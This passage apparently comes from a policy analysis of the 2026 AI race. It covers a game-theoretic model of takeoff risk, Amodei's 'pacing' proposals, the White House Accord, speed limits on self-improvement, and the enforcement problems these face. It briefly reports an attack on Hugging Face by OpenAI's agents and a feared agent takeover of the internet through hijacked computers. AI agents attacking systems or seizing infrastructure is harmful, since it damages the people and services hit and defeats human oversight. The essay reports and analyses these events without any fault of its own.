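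Two other 2026 models help show which results depend on Gan's assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time. They can race forever only if the risk of disaster is low. Greater danger also gives Gan's developers more reason to slow down, but each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so his model cannot show whether the threat of retaliation would keep developers to an agreement.

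Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources go to speed when there are more firms, but they assume a fixed pool of resources. In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power, and the reduction in total hazard that would justify a month's delay rises from 0.050 with two developers to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. If each additional developer also adds its own danger, developers may do less capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five developers.

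### From Amodei's essay to the Accord

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made him fear that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

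Amodei called his proposal pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning about 2023 is the usual argument for deferring alignment work, but he thought the time to do that work had now come.

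The plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting outsiders check a company's work is different from slowing down, and that Amodei looked to others for the slowdown itself. He wanted the American government to exempt the companies' talks from antitrust law. He also called an international speed limit on self-improving AI just on the edge of what was possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles.

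Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centers, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk mentioned no specific policy.

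Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global decisions about the technology. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei, but Alberto concludes that the slowdown was unlikely without Trump and Xi.

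The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came 17 days after the essay. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, does not require the companies to publish audit results, and sets no limit on the pace of development. According to its text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

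In Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by arriving early. It could still lower the risk if audits made companies do more safety work or made that work more effective. In the cases he calculates where safety research becomes more productive, developers cancel 26–34% of the gain by going faster. The model does not cover how well auditors catch problems, which may be where the Accord would do the most good.

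Companies kept discussing the pace of development privately. In October, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had been considering, and it looked hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders each published a plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier developers, who would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model, began using one internally or released one. Regulators could block any of these steps if the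 danger was unacceptable.

The speed limit would make Anthropic's own 14-day rule compulsory and lengthen it to between 60 and 90 days. It would exempt safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. People could use the wait to study the new model before it helped to change anything else.

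OpenAI published a shorter essay by Altman and Brockman, who proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

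OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and Altman and Brockman call the measure their closest approximation to a model's IQ. OpenAI published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. A threshold based only on perplexity after pretraining would miss what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, so the other tests would have to measure that.

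The two proposals overlap more than their wording suggests. Amodei's last principle would also stop developers from passing capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic wants a government agency to set the thresholds, while OpenAI emphasizes shared standards for developers. Neither company specifies the level at which a developer would have to stop, and they could easily disagree about it, because a low threshold hurts whichever company reaches it first.

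### How much the delays would buy

By then Anthropic had put off training its next model by six weeks and barred new frontier models from capability research for 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei saying the wait could lengthen over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour instead of stopping. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

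Häggström supposes that the race might take six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, though less in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much delays of this size would reduce risk. The table starts from his 75% risk, and its first two rows are estimates based on his figure for a month of delay. In his model, developers slow down by giving less computing power to research, so the figures apply only roughly to a waiting period.

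| Delay to the end of takeoff | One developer alone | All three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 74% | 72% |
| 12 weeks | 73% | 69% |
| 12 months | About 67% | 47% |
| 51 months | 57% | 6% |

The voluntary delays barely change the risk, even if everyone copies them. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could matter much more, provided it applied to every leading developer and progress depended on the newest model.

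### What the other developers did

Google showed the least sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker, which is not among the strongest sources, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei considered those signs a reason to slow down, but Google does not seem to have announced any delay.

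Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models too. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, published on 26 November, mentions that OpenAI had recently released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, weeks after the company's training pause ended. He also reports very positive early feedback on Neon.

Frequent releases are weak evidence about pacing in Amodei's sense. A company that releases a model in November may have done most of the training before September, and pacing would allow new models as long as the safety work was finished. Better evidence would be a record of when each company started its large training runs and what share of its computing power went to capability research, but no company has published one.

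xAI and Meta signed the Accord, but signing required no change in speed. Mowshowitz doubts that a legal duty to publish risk reports would constrain either company if it chose to game the rules. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same. Chinese developers did not sign, and Beijing took part only through a separate arrangement. The White House announced an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not oblige either country to slow down.

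### China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing theft of models and stopping competitors from training their own systems on American models' outputs. He still opposes a full pause, also to protect that lead.

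A lead of that size limits what a domestic slowdown can achieve. Gan's full common rule would add 51 months, more than four times the longest lead Amodei suggests. A rule that used up a whole 12-month lead would still leave a 47% risk in the model, and Chinese developers would have caught up by then.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American developers resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay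 ahead.

Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take. Amodei hopes another year or two is enough, and the American lead could provide most of that time. But if the research takes five or ten years, no domestic policy can provide enough time, and a deal with China becomes essential, however unlikely it looks. A pause could also give up part of the lead without persuading Beijing. Lifland accepts that risk because he expects racing to be worse.

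### A club of incumbents

Some critics fear that an agreement between leading companies would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that developers who can afford large legal teams would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also objects that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the concern about competition, but a new company would face the full rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

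Antitrust law is an obstacle for a related reason. Competitors who agree to delay their products usually harm customers. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for developers to stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It describes four versions, from purely voluntary pauses to legally required ones, and identifies antitrust risk as a particular difficulty. If the law required pauses, companies would not need to agree among themselves.

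Gan thinks regulators could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. In his model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 81% with four developers to 53% with two, so the concentration that worries Le Pogam would make the race safer. But the model leaves out the harm to customers from weaker competition and the danger of a few companies controlling very powerful AI.

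### Promises that nobody can check

When every developer keeps to the level set by the common rule, any one of them gains by secretly speeding up, so an agreement depends on enforcement. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to provide it.

So far they have not had the access that companies promised. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a real conflict, since even companies with no misconduct to hide have trade secrets, and full access is expensive and inconvenient. He also worries about compulsory audits, because every major developer already tests its models, and a law requiring tests achieves little unless somebody can stop a company that fails them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its own separate policy, which shows how a company can treat a legal report as a formality.

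OpenAI's publication of its perplexity record could also help by showing rivals how fast it is moving. Under Gan's assumptions, a developer's choice of speed depends partly on its rivals' choices, which it currently has to guess. But a company can choose which measurements to publish, and a flattering or selective record could mislead rivals about its pace.

### Which predictions have held so far

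The outcome fits Gan's account of the Accord. Companies agreed to controls and audits, made no joint promise about speed and kept releasing models. But Gan wrote the paper after they had signed, so his account explains the outcome but did not predict it. The takeoff he models also had not begun, since no company had an automated coder.

His claim that rivals respond little to one company's restraint is untested. Google's releases after Anthropic disclosed its delay on 26 October fit this claim, but Google had probably trained those models already. By early December, rivals had known Amodei's full reasons and the planned January start for only a few days.

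OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay are consistent with the model because they were small, even though both companies slowed down alone and said it hurt them. A racing developer has already chosen the speed that maximizes its expected payoff, so slowing slightly barely changes that payoff, because the lower risk nearly offsets the worse odds of winning. By a rough calculation from Gan's figures, slowing by six weeks lowers a developer's expected payoff by only about 0.1%, while slowing by a year lowers it by about 6%. A developer that slowed by a year while its rivals did not would be much stronger evidence that the model leaves out something important, such as conscience or fear of being sued.

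Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the timing of events better. In their model, high risk makes restraint possible, and the leaders began to support pacing after the Hugging Face attack and signs of faster progress had made the danger look greater. OpenAI also complained that it could not tell whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, which matches Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress undermines restraint. But these are only two matches with a broad theory, and fear of regulation could explain the same behavior.

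Amodei's "race to the top" has had one clear success. Within a day, OpenAI matched his promise to admit evaluators, and in November it signed agreements with four outside organizations. Nobody matched Anthropic's delay in its first few days. We would expect this from competitors weighing their losses, because admitting evaluators means some inconvenience and less secrecy, while a delay means giving up part of a lead. Admitting evaluators is still a useful first step, since companies cannot enforce a limit on speed until someone they trust can see how fast each of them is going.
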